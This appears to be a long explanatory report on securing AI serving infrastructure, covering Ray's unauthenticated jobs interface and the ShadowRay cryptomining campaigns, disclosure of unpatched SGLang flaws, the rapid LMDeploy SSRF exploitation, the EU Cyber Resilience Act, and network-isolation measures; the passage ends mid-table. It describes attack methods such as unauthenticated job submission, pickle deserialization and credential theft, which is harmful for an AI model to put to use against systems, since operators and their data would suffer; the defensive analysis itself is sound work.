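Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python work across a cluster of machines. A programmer writes ordinary functions, and Ray runs copies of them wherever processors or GPUs are free. Companies use it to train models and to serve models too large for one machine. Anyscale, which developed Ray, counts Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*.

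For most of Ray's history, anyone who could reach a cluster over the network could run commands on it without logging in. In 2023, researchers reported this as a critical flaw, CVE-2023-48022. Ray's maker, Anyscale, replied that running code was Ray's purpose, and released no patch. Attackers have since used the feature in at least two campaigns, which provide evidence for testing both sides' arguments.

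### What the jobs interface allows

A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and usually several worker nodes, which do most of it. The head node runs a web server that provides both a dashboard, where developers follow the progress of their programs, and the jobs interface. A developer submits a job, which consists of a command and any files it needs, and Ray runs the command on the cluster and returns the output. The command can start any program, not just Python.

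Until version 2.52, released in November 2025, Ray had no login for this interface. Anyone who reached the dashboard's port had the same access as a developer, including to the command history, which can contain passwords.

An intruder can get the same access through Ray Client, which lets developers control a cluster from their own computers. Ray's components also exchange Python objects in an extension of pickle, which is another way in. Ray's security page therefore tells operators to keep all of this traffic on an isolated network. Ray doesn't isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other, so an intruder's job may be able to read other jobs' data, model weights and cloud credentials.

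### Anyscale's case for leaving it alone

Bishop Fox, Sierra Haex and Protect AI reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale fixed four of them. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (30 November 2023), the company explained why it did not consider the fifth a vulnerability, "or even a bug".

Anyscale argues that customers use Ray to send code to a group of machines and have it run there, so a patch that stopped Ray from running supplied code would remove the product. It illustrated the point with one of the flaws it had fixed, in which a malformed web request could make the dashboard run code. The company agreed that this was a bug, but the bug gave attackers no new power because anyone who could send the request could also have submitted the same code as a job.

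Anyscale therefore placed Ray's security boundary outside the cluster and left operators to keep untrusted machines out with firewalls and private networks. Ray cannot do this itself because it cannot distinguish a training experiment from an attack.

Anyscale had also considered adding a login but worried that it would create a "facade of security" that operators might trust too much. This concern was reasonable, because a password on the dashboard alone would have left the internal ports open, and an operator who saw a login page might have assumed that the whole cluster was safe to put on the internet.

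Anyscale acknowledged that others could reasonably disagree, and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of defence. Oligo Security, which later found the attacks, gives a more practical reason for the delay. It says Anyscale regarded the missing feature as technical debt, but adding it was complex and could break existing programs.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that an attacker who can reach the dashboard already has permission to run code. Open WebUI's developers used similar reasoning to get a CVE withdrawn, but in their software an administrator had to grant that permission first. In Ray, a single mistake in a firewall rule gave it to everyone on the internet without anyone granting it.

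### Why operators exposed their clusters

Oligo replied that operators often did not maintain the boundary Anyscale had set. Many ready-made templates for running Ray in the cloud made the dashboard listen on every network interface and forwarded its port, which could expose it to the internet. Ray's official Kubernetes guide also encouraged people to expose the dashboard. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the jobs interface or the CVE. An engineer could set up a working cluster by following the instructions without reading the page that explained the danger.

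A private network is not always enough either. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes a separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that let a malicious website reach Ray through a developer's browser. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, but attackers have since exploited it.

### How a disputed CVE drops out of view

When a vendor rejects a report, the CVE Program can tag the record "disputed", which means the program has not decided who is right. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the official record, has this tag, a severity score of 9.8 and a note giving Anyscale's position.

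Companies rarely read CVE records one by one. Oligo found that many tools that check installed software for known CVEs ignored disputed ones, so their users got no warning. Google's OSV database did not list the flaw when Oligo checked in early 2024.

The entry now exists, but its list of affected versions could mislead users. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) takes its data from GitHub, whose staff reviewed the advisory only on 30 September 2025, 22 months after publication. GitHub does not send users automatic alerts about advisories it hasn't reviewed. The entry lists every version up to 2.49.2 as affected and names no fixed version. A tool that relied on this list would report versions 2.50 and 2.51 as unaffected, although neither had a login, so an engineer could upgrade and see the alert disappear while the cluster remained as open as before.

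The official record is even narrower. Its machine-readable part, which CISA added, lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. There, on 29 March 2024, CISA noted that a demonstration of the attack existed but did not mention real attacks, which Oligo had already reported. A company that used this assessment to decide what to fix first would have underestimated the urgency.

Researchers reported the same behaviour again under new CVE numbers. GitLab's *CVE-2024-57000* (2025) describes one such report, which covered versions 2.9.3 to 2.40.0 and was withdrawn as a duplicate.

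Some scanners could still detect the flaw because they connect to a running server and test how it responds, whatever its version number. Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) documents a check of this kind, published on 19 April 2024, within a month of Oligo's report. The check could find an exposed dashboard only if a company used that type of scanner and included the right machines in the scan. There was no patch to recommend, so Tenable advised users to review their security boundary and restrict access.

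### The first campaign

Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters, containing thousands of servers. The victims included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities. The attackers submitted jobs through the open interface, installed cryptocurrency miners and kept connections open so they could return.

Oligo found that the machines held database passwords, keys for logging in to other servers, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Many clusters ran as root and had access to their owners' cloud accounts. The job histories show that attackers read files of password hashes, the scrambled form in which a system stores passwords. Oligo established that attackers could have taken most of the other credentials, but did not establish whether they had.

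The start date of the attacks is uncertain. The first mining program Oligo noticed had been installed on 21 February 2024. It connected to a server that had been accepting such connections since 5 September 2023, almost three months before the CVE became public, so Oligo inferred that the attacks might have begun that September. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024, but it takes those dates from Oligo's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

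Oligo also estimated that the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars, though this is not the amount stolen. At the highest price Oligo quotes, $858,480 per machine per year, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The attackers' income is unknown, but one of their accounts ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings.

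Anyscale responded quickly to the reports but did not change its view of the flaw. In its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* of 27 March 2024, the company described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a tool that checks for open ports. The tool runs on a Ray machine and has an outside server try to connect back. Anyscale warned that the tool can miss an exposed cluster if a firewall forwards traffic from a differently numbered port. It can also raise a false alarm, because it does not check whether the program behind the port is Ray or requires a login. Even so, the tool suited the problem better than a list of versions, because it tested whether outsiders could reach the cluster.

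### ShadowRay 2.0

On 18 November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that a different group was using the same open interface. Oligo had noticed the attacks early that month but found signs that they might have started about 14 months before, in September 2024.

The attackers searched the internet automatically for dashboards that would run a job. Once they had access to a cluster, they used Ray's own scheduler, which distributes work across machines, to start their program on every machine without breaking into each one separately. Infected clusters then searched for more victims, so the campaign could spread without the attackers directing each step.

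Mining cryptocurrency was again the main purpose. The program typically limited itself to about 60% of a cluster's processors, making it less noticeable, and hid its GPU use from Ray's dashboard. It also shut down rival groups' mining programs on the same machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from comments and redundant lines in the code that a language model had probably written much of it.

One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. A separate server gave access to 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Oligo also found stolen database credentials and a tool for overwhelming other websites with traffic.

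Removing the attackers' accounts barely slowed them down. They distributed their program through GitLab, a site for sharing code, until GitLab closed the account on 5 November. Five days later they were using GitHub. GitHub blocked their account there on 17 November, and the attackers had a new one within two hours.

Lumelsky and Elbaz do not say how many clusters this group took over, so it is unclear whether the second campaign was larger than the first. Their company sells software for detecting such attacks and has an interest in presenting the threat as serious. But the attacks worked on up-to-date versions of Ray, so regular upgrades did not protect an exposed cluster.

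### Are 230,000 servers really exposed?

The report's most widely quoted number is its count of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. The count comes from Shodan, a search engine that connects to addresses across the internet and records the responses. The search counted responses that looked like Ray's dashboard but did not test whether each server would run a job.

Lumelsky and Elbaz are inconsistent about the number of exposed servers. They give it as "more than 230,000" in the introduction and "over 200,000" later. They contrast it with "a few thousand" at the time of the first campaign, but their map's caption describes a tenfold increase, which would mean about 20,000 were exposed before.

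They also acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract and study attackers, but don't estimate how many. The share could be large. Security companies had good reason to imitate Ray after Oligo publicised the first campaign. Shodan also records each responding port separately, so a few decoys that answer on many ports could add a great deal to the total.

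During the first campaign, Oligo wrote of thousands of compromised servers, but Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 hosts with an exposed dashboard on 28 March 2024. Some of the difference may come from what each company counted. A cluster of several hundred machines normally has one dashboard, so Censys would have counted it once, while Oligo could have counted every machine.

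A count of dashboards can also understate the damage. The cluster of more than a thousand machines that Oligo found in 2025 would probably have appeared in a scan as a single address. The figure of 230,000 is therefore best read as the number of Ray-like responses on the internet in November 2025. Nobody can estimate the number of vulnerable companies from it without knowing what share of the responses came from honeypots. The reason to take the flaw seriously is the compromised clusters that Oligo examined directly.

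### A login that was off by default

The PyTorch Foundation took on Ray as a hosted project on 22 October 2025, shortly before the second campaign came to light (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, 2025). The foundation also hosts PyTorch and vLLM, whose maintainers likewise expect operators to isolate the network. There is no evidence that the move influenced what Ray's developers did next.

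The login Anyscale had promised in 2023 arrived almost two years later, in Ray 2.52. Saglam (2025) announced it in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* on 21 November, three days after Oligo's second report. All parts of a cluster share one token, which works like a password, and Ray drops any request that doesn't include it. The check covers internal services as well as the dashboard and the jobs interface, which largely meets Anyscale's earlier concern that a login would leave internal services unprotected.

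However, the announcement was unclear about whether operators had to turn the feature on. Saglam wrote that it would "ship as an opt-out", which normally means it is on unless the operator turns it off. But in the next sentence Saglam wrote that it would become the default in future releases, and the post's instructions relied on a setting that enabled it.

VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* stated that the login was off unless the operator enabled it. Later documentation supports this by describing version 2.59 as the first to turn tokens on by default, and only for local clusters. Saglam probably meant "opt-in". The mistake matters because an operator who read only the announcement could have upgraded and believed that the cluster now required a token.

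VulnCheck gave the insecure default its own identifier, CVE-2025-34351, on 26 November 2025. Six days later it withdrew the identifier at the request of MITRE, which helps run the CVE Program. According to NVD, it was withdrawn because the report did not describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and because it conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

These reasons are hard to reconcile, because Anyscale also uses its security model to contest the older CVE, which the program has kept as disputed. The program apparently accepts a vendor's account of its security boundary as grounds for refusing a new identifier, but not always for deleting an old one. The withdrawal also didn't reach every database. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) still listed the rejected flaw as critical with no solution available, although operators could have fixed it by turning on token authentication.

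Ray's developers have since been changing the default in stages:

| Ray version | Cluster that a script starts on one machine | Head node that an operator starts by command | Worker nodes that join it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No token authentication | No token authentication | No token authentication |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Off unless enabled | Off unless enabled | Off unless enabled |
| From 2.59 | On; Ray creates a token | On if a token already exists; otherwise Ray starts without one and logs a warning | Off unless enabled |
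| From 2.61 | On | On; Ray refuses to start without a token | On; the node needs the cluster's token |

On 22 October 2026, the newest release listed on pepy.tech's *ray* page was 2.59.0, published on 2 October. In mid-November, Ray's token guide still told operators to prepare for 2.61. An operator who starts a multi-machine cluster on version 2.59 may therefore still get one that requires no login, with only a line in the log to show it.

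Version 2.59 can also cause trouble for operators who already have a token. The head node detects the token and starts to require it, but worker nodes don't use theirs unless the operator changes a setting, so they cannot join the cluster. Some operators will probably solve this by turning authentication off.

Many clusters run older versions anyway. The eight most downloaded versions over the quarter to October 2026 ranged from 2.53.0 to 2.58.0 and made up just over half of all downloads, though their share of working clusters may differ because automated systems account for many downloads. All eight support tokens but leave them off by default, so operators have to enable them.

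### Who was right about the login?

Anyscale was right that no patch could make it safe to let strangers use Ray. Tokens have not changed this, because anyone with the token can still run any command. Developers who share a cluster also share its token, so it doesn't limit what they can do to one another.

Ray sends the token unencrypted over an ordinary web connection, and the token never expires. If an operator exposes a dashboard to the internet without adding encryption, anyone who can read the traffic could steal the token. Ray's developers therefore still require a controlled network, and some suppliers, such as Red Hat, now build network isolation into their own platforms.

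In both campaigns, attackers submitted jobs without any password or key. Requiring a token would not have been a perfect barrier, but it would have blocked those requests even on a badly configured network, unless the attackers had first obtained the token. Anyscale's only counterargument was that a login might make operators feel safe exposing more clusters. It may have that effect, though nobody has measured it, but operators were already exposing clusters without a login.

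Oligo's criticism is strongest as an objection to the default setting. Calling the flaw unpatched is less helpful, because it suggests that a new version could have fixed the problem without changing anything else. Requiring a login creates work that a normal patch doesn't, because operators must distribute a token to every machine and program that connects, and a cluster stops working if they miss one. That was a fair reason for Anyscale to phase in the requirement, but it does less to justify taking two years to offer a login as an option.

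Both sides of the debate over whether CVE-2023-48022 is a vulnerability agreed that a stranger could run code on an exposed cluster, but they disagreed about who should prevent it. The design left that work to operators, who often did not know they were responsible for it.

Ray 2.61 moves part of that work back into the software. According to the documentation for that release, a machine whose authentication settings don't match the cluster's cannot connect, and Ray never retries without a token. SGLang's loaders, by contrast, turned off their own restrictions after a failure. Operators can still run Ray without authentication, but they have to disable it explicitly on every machine, and the head node then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on the cluster.

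## How are flaws made public when no fix is coming?

People who find a security flaw usually report it to the software's maintainers in private and publish the details once a patch is out. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, lets users install the patch before most attackers learn about the flaw. If the maintainers never answer, the finder must either stay silent or publish a flaw that nobody can patch yet. Organisations that handle many reports set a deadline in advance, after which they publish. In 2026, four notices about the serving engine SGLang disclosed 13 flaws in this way, and none had an official patch at the time.

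### From private report to public notice

A researcher first sends the maintainers a description of the flaw, often with a demonstration. GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, has a private channel for these reports. A researcher who gets no reply, or wants help, can contact a coordinator.

CERT/CC checks each report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time. If it takes the case, it contacts the maintainers and plans a publication date. If the maintainers reply, it helps them develop and test a patch. It may also privately warn companies that build the software into their own products.

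Before publication, the flaw needs a CVE identifier, which only a CVE Numbering Authority can assign. A vendor that is an authority normally assigns identifiers for flaws in its own products, and CERT/CC does so for other vendors. CERT/CC sends a draft of its notice to the vendor and the researcher, typically one or two weeks before publishing it. If the vendor disputes the flaw, as Anyscale did with Ray, CERT/CC will publish the vendor's statement too.

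CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day deadline for publishing a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires a change to an industry standard. If a vendor doesn't respond, CERT/CC sends it a reminder, tries to warn companies that depend on the software, and publishes by the same deadline.

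RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy* also gives vendors 45 days, but cuts this to 14 if they don't respond to the first messages. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days to fix the flaw or publish an advisory. SGLang's developers fixed several flaws despite never having answered messages about them, so silence doesn't always mean that no fix is coming. This weakens the case for giving silent vendors less time.

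### March: a repair after publication

Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported the first flaws on 4 February 2026 to SGLang, through GitHub's private channel, and to CERT/CC. CERT/CC opened a case on 9 February and set publication for 26 March, 45 days later. It wrote directly to the maintainers on 17 February and planned to ask CISA for help. Nobody from SGLang replied. In early March, CERT/CC's Christopher Cullen wrote a patch and submitted it to the project, which did not adopt it.

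Two of the flaws were in network sockets that unpickled messages from anyone who could connect. One socket belonged to SGLang's optional image and video generator, and the other to an optional feature that runs part of a model on separate machines. The last flaw was in a script that replays crash records, and an attacker could exploit it only by getting someone to open a malicious file.

Orca published its findings on 11 March, and CERT/CC followed a day later, two weeks before the planned date. CERT/CC told users to keep the affected interfaces off untrusted networks. Orca also advised users to turn off the two features if they weren't using them, and to avoid replaying crash records from untrusted sources.

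A week later, an outside contributor proposed putting SGLang's pickle filter in front of all three flaws, in *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026). SGLang's engineers, who had not answered CERT/CC, reviewed the proposal within days. One of them, ShangmingCai, asked for proof that it would not slow the engine down. The contributor measured a delay of at most half a microsecond per message.

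ShangmingCai also gave the nearest thing to a public response from the maintainers, writing that serving engines usually run on guarded private networks, so the problems were "not as severe as depicted in the CVE". Another engineer, kpham-sgl, thought the repair was too weak because attackers could always find a way around the filter, and posted an example that Anthropic's Claude model had suggested.

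The contributor therefore kept the filter only for the crash script, which still had to read old pickle files, and left the sockets for a later change. The two discussed whether to have senders sign their messages with a secret key or to replace pickle with MessagePack. The project accepted the narrower fix on 27 March.

On 7 April, CERT/CC revised its notice to say that version 0.5.10 addressed all three flaws, so a different change must have dealt with the sockets. The fix for the crash script is a filter that SGLang's own reviewer thought could be bypassed, so users of the patched version should still avoid opening crash records from strangers.

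### May to July: ten more flaws

Antiproof told SGLang's maintainers about the next set of flaws on 10 March and got no answer. CERT/CC notified the project on 2 April and published on Monday 18 May, one day after the 45-day disclosure period ended. The notice covered the custom logit processor, a socket in the image and video generator that unpickled messages, and an upload feature that let an outsider write files anywhere the server could.

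CERT/CC again recommended restricting and segmenting the network. This works for the socket, which only SGLang's own processes need to reach. It helps less with the upload flaw, which attackers can exploit through the same web API that customers use. An operator who has to keep the API open could block the image- and video-editing requests at a proxy, but the notice did not suggest this.

CERT/CC and Antiproof disagree about who was exposed. According to CERT/CC, the socket accepted connections from other machines by default. Antiproof found that the code defaulted to localhost, but every serving example in SGLang's installation guide changed this. Operators who had copied an example were at risk by either account, but those who kept the default could have spent time responding to a risk they didn't face.

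Databases also listed different ranges of affected versions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-536* (2026), published on 29 June, listed 0.5.12 as the last affected version but gave no fixed version. Snyk marked every version from 0.5.5 onwards as affected. As with Ray, a scanner that relied on OSV's range would have stopped warning users who upgraded past 0.5.12, although nobody had recorded a fix.

The next notice, on 16 July, concerned a single flaw, CVE-2026-14890. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes another socket that unpickled messages without requiring a login. The socket belonged to an optional backup system for models spread over several GPUs. The maintainers had not replied, and there was no patch.

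This time, CERT/CC could offer more than network advice, because SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle with MessagePack in messages between the engine's processes. The engine still used pickle by default, so CERT/CC advised users to set `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` to false.

On 30 July, CERT/CC published six more flaws after again failing to reach the maintainers. Five were the filter bypass (CVE-2026-15969), the unsafe weight loader (CVE-2026-15976), the debugging-port flaw, the leak of model weights and the leak of API keys. In the sixth, an image link in a request could make the server contact internal services or reveal its own files.

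CERT/CC repeated its earlier advice and told users to disable any API addresses they did not need. Changing the pickle setting would probably not help with all six flaws, since the image-link flaw, for example, doesn't involve pickle. The key leak could also affect a fairly careful operator, because it occurred when the server's only key was the administrator key.

### What later versions fixed

LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) describes version 1.0.0, released in December, as consolidating earlier work and clarifying the rules for compatibility and upgrades. PyTorchKR describes two security fixes that missed this release. One lets operators require an API key on the image and video server. The other stops SGLang from fetching images and other media from private addresses, which would probably fix at least part of the image-link flaw from July.

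| CERT/CC notice | Flaws | Known fixes as of 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 3 | Version 0.5.10, though the crash script still relies on a filter |
| 18 May | 3 | None listed by OSV in late June for the socket flaw, and none confirmed since |
| 16 July | 1 | None confirmed; users can change the pickle setting |
| 30 July | 6 | None confirmed; a probable fix for the image-link flaw missed version 1.0.0 |

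A flaw may have been fixed even if no fix is recorded. SGLang fixed its chat-template flaw in April, but CERT/CC never added the fix to its notice. releasealert.dev's *CVE History* lists an older flaw as fixed in version 0.5.4, although the developers had never answered the person who reported it. Operators who need certainty have to check the code or ask the developers.

Operators who add the administrator key that SGLang 1.0.0 requires should also set an ordinary API key, unless the developers confirm that they have fixed the July leak. The release replaces the older gateway program with a router that cannot check clients' keys, so anyone who relied on the gateway for those checks needs another proxy.

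### Why maintainers don't answer

The discussion of the March fix suggests that SGLang's silence was partly a communication problem. In that thread, CERT/CC's coordinator asked whether someone from the project could join its coordination platform, because earlier attempts to find a representative had failed. The engineers responded quickly to a code change proposed where they normally worked, but they may not have seen the private reports, or may have had nobody responsible for them.

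SGLang's maintainers had a lot to read. GitHub numbers a project's issues and proposed code changes in one sequence. The March fix was number 20,904, and a report about the debugging port that OffSeq cited on 16 October was number 44,188. That is more than 23,000 new items in seven months, or about 110 a day. The package index ecosyste.ms counted 15.7 million downloads of SGLang in one month in spring 2026 but only six listed maintainers, though more people contribute code.

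Many open-source projects depend on one or two volunteers, who have no duty to answer anyone by a deadline. AI-written reports have added to their work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 after a flood of plausible but false ones, many written with AI. In summer 2025, he estimated that about 5% of that year's reports described a real flaw.

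More capable models can find real flaws. Maintainers can close a false report once they have checked it, but a genuine one requires a repair, tests and a new release. One researcher with an AI tool can also send more reports than a small team can handle.

Even a project without a security team can name a contact and say how quickly it expects to answer. People who report flaws can help by attaching a tested fix, as long as they send it privately, because a public code change reveals the flaw to anyone who follows the project.

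### The case for publishing without a fix

Operators can close a port or turn off a feature only if they know they need to. Most of SGLang's 13 flaws were in optional features or depended on particular settings, so many operators could have protected themselves without a patch.

Keeping a flaw quiet doesn't stop other people from finding it. Antiproof independently discovered one of the sockets Stepansky had reported and told SGLang about it on 10 March, five weeks after he did. An attacker could have found it in the same period, and the operators would have had no warning.

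Publication can also lead to a fix. In the March case, 36 days of private contact had produced no reply, but within a week of CERT/CC's notice an outsider proposed a fix and cited the notice as a reason. LMCache's fix also came soon after publication. But six weeks after the May notice, the databases still listed no fixed version of the socket flaw.

Another reason for coordinators to publish, according to CERT/CC, is that researchers who feel ignored may otherwise release the details themselves to pressure the vendor, sometimes with a working exploit. A coordinator's notice is usually more restrained.

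The main objection to publishing a flaw that has no fix is that attackers read the notices too. An attacker needs to find only one exposed server, whereas every operator has to see the notice, work out whether it applies and make a change. Publication therefore increases the danger for operators who don't follow security news, and their servers are probably the least well protected.

Some critics have objected to the delay before disclosure. When CERT/CC introduced the 45-day rule in 2000, Allan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also thought CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did.

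### How fast attackers used the LMDeploy notice

Attackers can act on a public notice within hours. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports an attack on a flaw in the serving engine LMDeploy 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub added the flaw to its main advisory database. No exploit code was publicly available. Sysdig believes the advisory was enough to build the attack from, because it identified the file, the input involved and the missing check.

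The flaw was a server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. LMDeploy fetched any image link in a user's request without checking where it led. The attacker used this to look for cloud credentials and databases on the server's internal network. They sent ten requests in eight minutes to a decoy that Sysdig had set up after GitHub published the advisory.

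Sysdig's figure of "13 hours" counts from 21 April, when the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database, to the attack. Sysdig chose that starting point because people can easily search the database but have to follow each project page separately. LMDeploy's maintainers had published the advisory on their own project page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack, and the CVE record appeared on 20 April, 31 hours before it. Sysdig's decoy could not have recorded any earlier attack, so somebody may have used the flaw sooner.

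Accounts of the flaw differ. CipherWatch's *LMDeploy RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33626 Weaponised in the Wild 13 Hours After Disclosure* calls it a deserialization flaw with a score of 9.8, fixed in version 0.8.4 and made public on 24 April. That date is two days after the attack Sysdig recorded. The maintainers' advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026), describes a request forgery, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) gives a score of 7.5 and lists all versions before 0.12.3 as affected. An operator who followed CipherWatch's mistaken advice and installed 0.8.4 would still have been vulnerable.

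The attack shows that a patch gives little protection in the first hours, because few operators can install an update overnight. Sysdig was recommending the fixed version, 0.12.3, on the day of the attack, so this case doesn't show what happens when somebody publishes a flaw without a fix. Without a patch, the danger continues until each operator finds a workaround.

One attack on a decoy also can't show how many real servers were at risk. Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing their speed. But the recorded requests are good evidence that attackers watch for flaws even in less popular engines, and that waiting for a flaw to enter the KEV catalog can be too slow, since the LMDeploy flaw wasn't listed there when Sysdig wrote about the attack.

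Publishing an unpatched flaw seems justified when the maintainers have had a fair chance to respond and operators have a workaround they can use immediately. Both conditions held for SGLang's March flaws. The case for publishing is weaker for flaws like the May upload flaw, where the notice offered few options to operators who needed an open API.

### What a useful notice contains

A notice about an unpatched flaw has to do some of a patch's work. Operators need to find out whether they are affected, reduce the risk and check whether somebody has already got in. Orca's March advisory covered much more of this than CERT/CC's May notice:

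| What operators need | Orca, March | CERT/CC, May |
|---|---|---|
| Affected settings | The optional features involved, and a statement that default text-only servers were safe from the two network flaws | The features involved, but no version numbers |
| A test for exposure | The port that the image and video generator used, which operators could try to reach from another machine | None |
| A workaround | Block the port, turn off unused features and avoid untrusted crash records | Restrict and segment the network |
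| Signs of compromise | Unexpected programs started by SGLang, files in unusual places and connections to unfamiliar addresses | None |

Workarounds are most useful when they interrupt the specific attack. For LMDeploy operators who could not upgrade, Sysdig suggested using a proxy to remove or rewrite image links, or turning off models that accept images. It also recommended an Amazon cloud setting that requires programs to obtain a token before requesting credentials. An attacker could not obtain that token through the LMDeploy flaw, so the setting would have protected the credentials even on an unpatched server. Sysdig also told operators to watch for connections from the engine to internal addresses, which should not occur in normal use.

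A notice also needs a date and someone to keep it current. CERT/CC provided both for its March notice, but not for its April one about chat templates.

The hardest choice is how much technical detail to include. Orca published the core of a working exploit, though operators could block a port without it. Leaving out exploit code and the exact location of a flaw makes an attacker do more work, though perhaps not much more if an AI model can search the source code. But those details can help outside programmers write a fix. A coordinator could publish the settings and workarounds immediately, share the technical details privately with people who can fix the flaw, and make those details public later.

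### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires some disclosure for software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer must send an early warning to a national security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both deadlines apply even if no patch exists. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

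The duty to report depends on whether attackers have exploited a flaw, not on its severity or how long it has gone unpatched. Orca knew of no attacks using SGLang's March flaws, so a company selling a product built on SGLang would have had nothing to report at that point, even if the rule had already applied. But a company that sold a product in the EU with the flaw used in the November attack on NEAR AI, and knew about that attack, would probably have had to report it.

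The Act treats open-source projects more leniently. Volunteers who contribute code have no reporting duties, and neither do developers who publish free software without making money from it. A company that builds that software into a commercial product is responsible for the product, including the open-source parts.

The Act defines "open-source software stewards" as foundations and similar organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts vLLM and Ray, probably fits this description, and LMSYS might. Stewards need a security policy and must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, but they cannot be fined. The article that sets these duties takes effect on the later start date, in December 2027.

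From the same date, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. SGLang and similar projects could therefore receive more ready-made patches, but the same maintainers could also have more reports to read.

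## How much does restricting network access protect?

Restricting network access works well against outside attackers who scan the internet for open ports, because they cannot send a harmful message to a port they cannot reach. It works less well against an intruder already inside the network, and it does little to stop harmful data that arrives through a connection the operator has to allow.

### An engine with four entrances

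Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot and runs its serving engine on two machines in a Kubernetes cluster. On each machine, the engine runs in a pod, a group of containers that share one network address. Each engine has four entrances:

- a chat address for customers
- an administration address, where staff can replace the model's weights
- a coordination socket, which the engine's own processes use to exchange messages
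- a cache socket, which the other machine uses to fetch saved results

One web server handles both the chat and administration addresses, as in vLLM, so they share a port. Both sockets unpickle whatever they receive. At first, everything listens on all network interfaces, the machines have public addresses, and nothing requires a login.

Only processes in the same pod need the coordination socket, so it can listen on localhost, which prevents an attacker on another machine from connecting to it. The cache socket can't be restricted this way because another machine needs to reach it.

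Roboflow, a company that makes image-recognition software, publishes its self-hosted model server on localhost by default for most ways of launching it. But operators cannot always choose which network interfaces their software listens on. According to the vLLM project, PyTorch may open a port on every interface even when vLLM runs on a single machine.

Following an installation guide can also remove a network restriction. A container normally has its own network, and other machines can reach only the ports the operator publishes. The command in Nvidia's *Running SGLang with Dynamo* puts the container on the host's network instead, so any port the engine opens on all interfaces is also open on the host.

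**A host firewall** filters connections by port and by the sender's IP address, whatever program is listening. vLLM's developers recommend blocking all incoming connections except those to the API server's port, and opening the internal ports only to trusted machines. Blocking by default also covers ports the operator doesn't know about. In the example, the firewall closes the cache socket to the internet but cannot block the administration address without also blocking the chat address, because they share a port.

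By default, Kubernetes lets every pod contact every other pod, so an intruder who takes over the company's website could attack the engine from there. A network policy can limit access to the cache socket to the engine's own pods. However, Kubernetes accepts a policy even if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce it, and policies often have no effect on pods that use the host's network directly. Operators should therefore test the policy by trying to connect from a pod it is supposed to block.

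Mutual TLS requires the client to prove its identity with a certificate, as the server already does in ordinary TLS. An attacker who gets past the address rules can still open a connection, but without a valid certificate the connection ends before the engine decodes any message. vLLM does not encrypt its internal channels itself, but its documentation suggests adding mutual TLS with a sidecar, a helper program that handles connections for the engine. An attacker can bypass the sidecar unless the engine's own socket is closed to other machines.

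A proxy can require a login and read the path in each request, so it can pass on chat requests and drop administrative ones. The operator also has to close the engine's web port to everyone except the proxy. This setup blocks anonymous requests and keeps customers from reaching the administration address.

vLLM's own API key is not enough for this. Besides leaving some control addresses open, it leaves open an address called `/invocations`, which offers the same use of the model as the protected addresses. A stranger could run prompts there at the owner's expense. A proxy's login can be weak too, as it was on the LiteLLM gateways that accepted a default master key.

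**Limits on outgoing traffic** restrict which machines the engine can contact. After a break-in, they may stop the intruder's program from taking the usual next steps, such as downloading more malware, joining a cryptocurrency mining pool or sending the model's weights to an outside server. They don't prevent the break-in itself. In the example, the engine is allowed to contact only the other engine and an internal store of approved models.

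The table shows who can reach each entrance as the company adds these measures one after another.

| Measure added | Chat address | Administration address | Coordination socket | Cache socket | Where the engine can connect |
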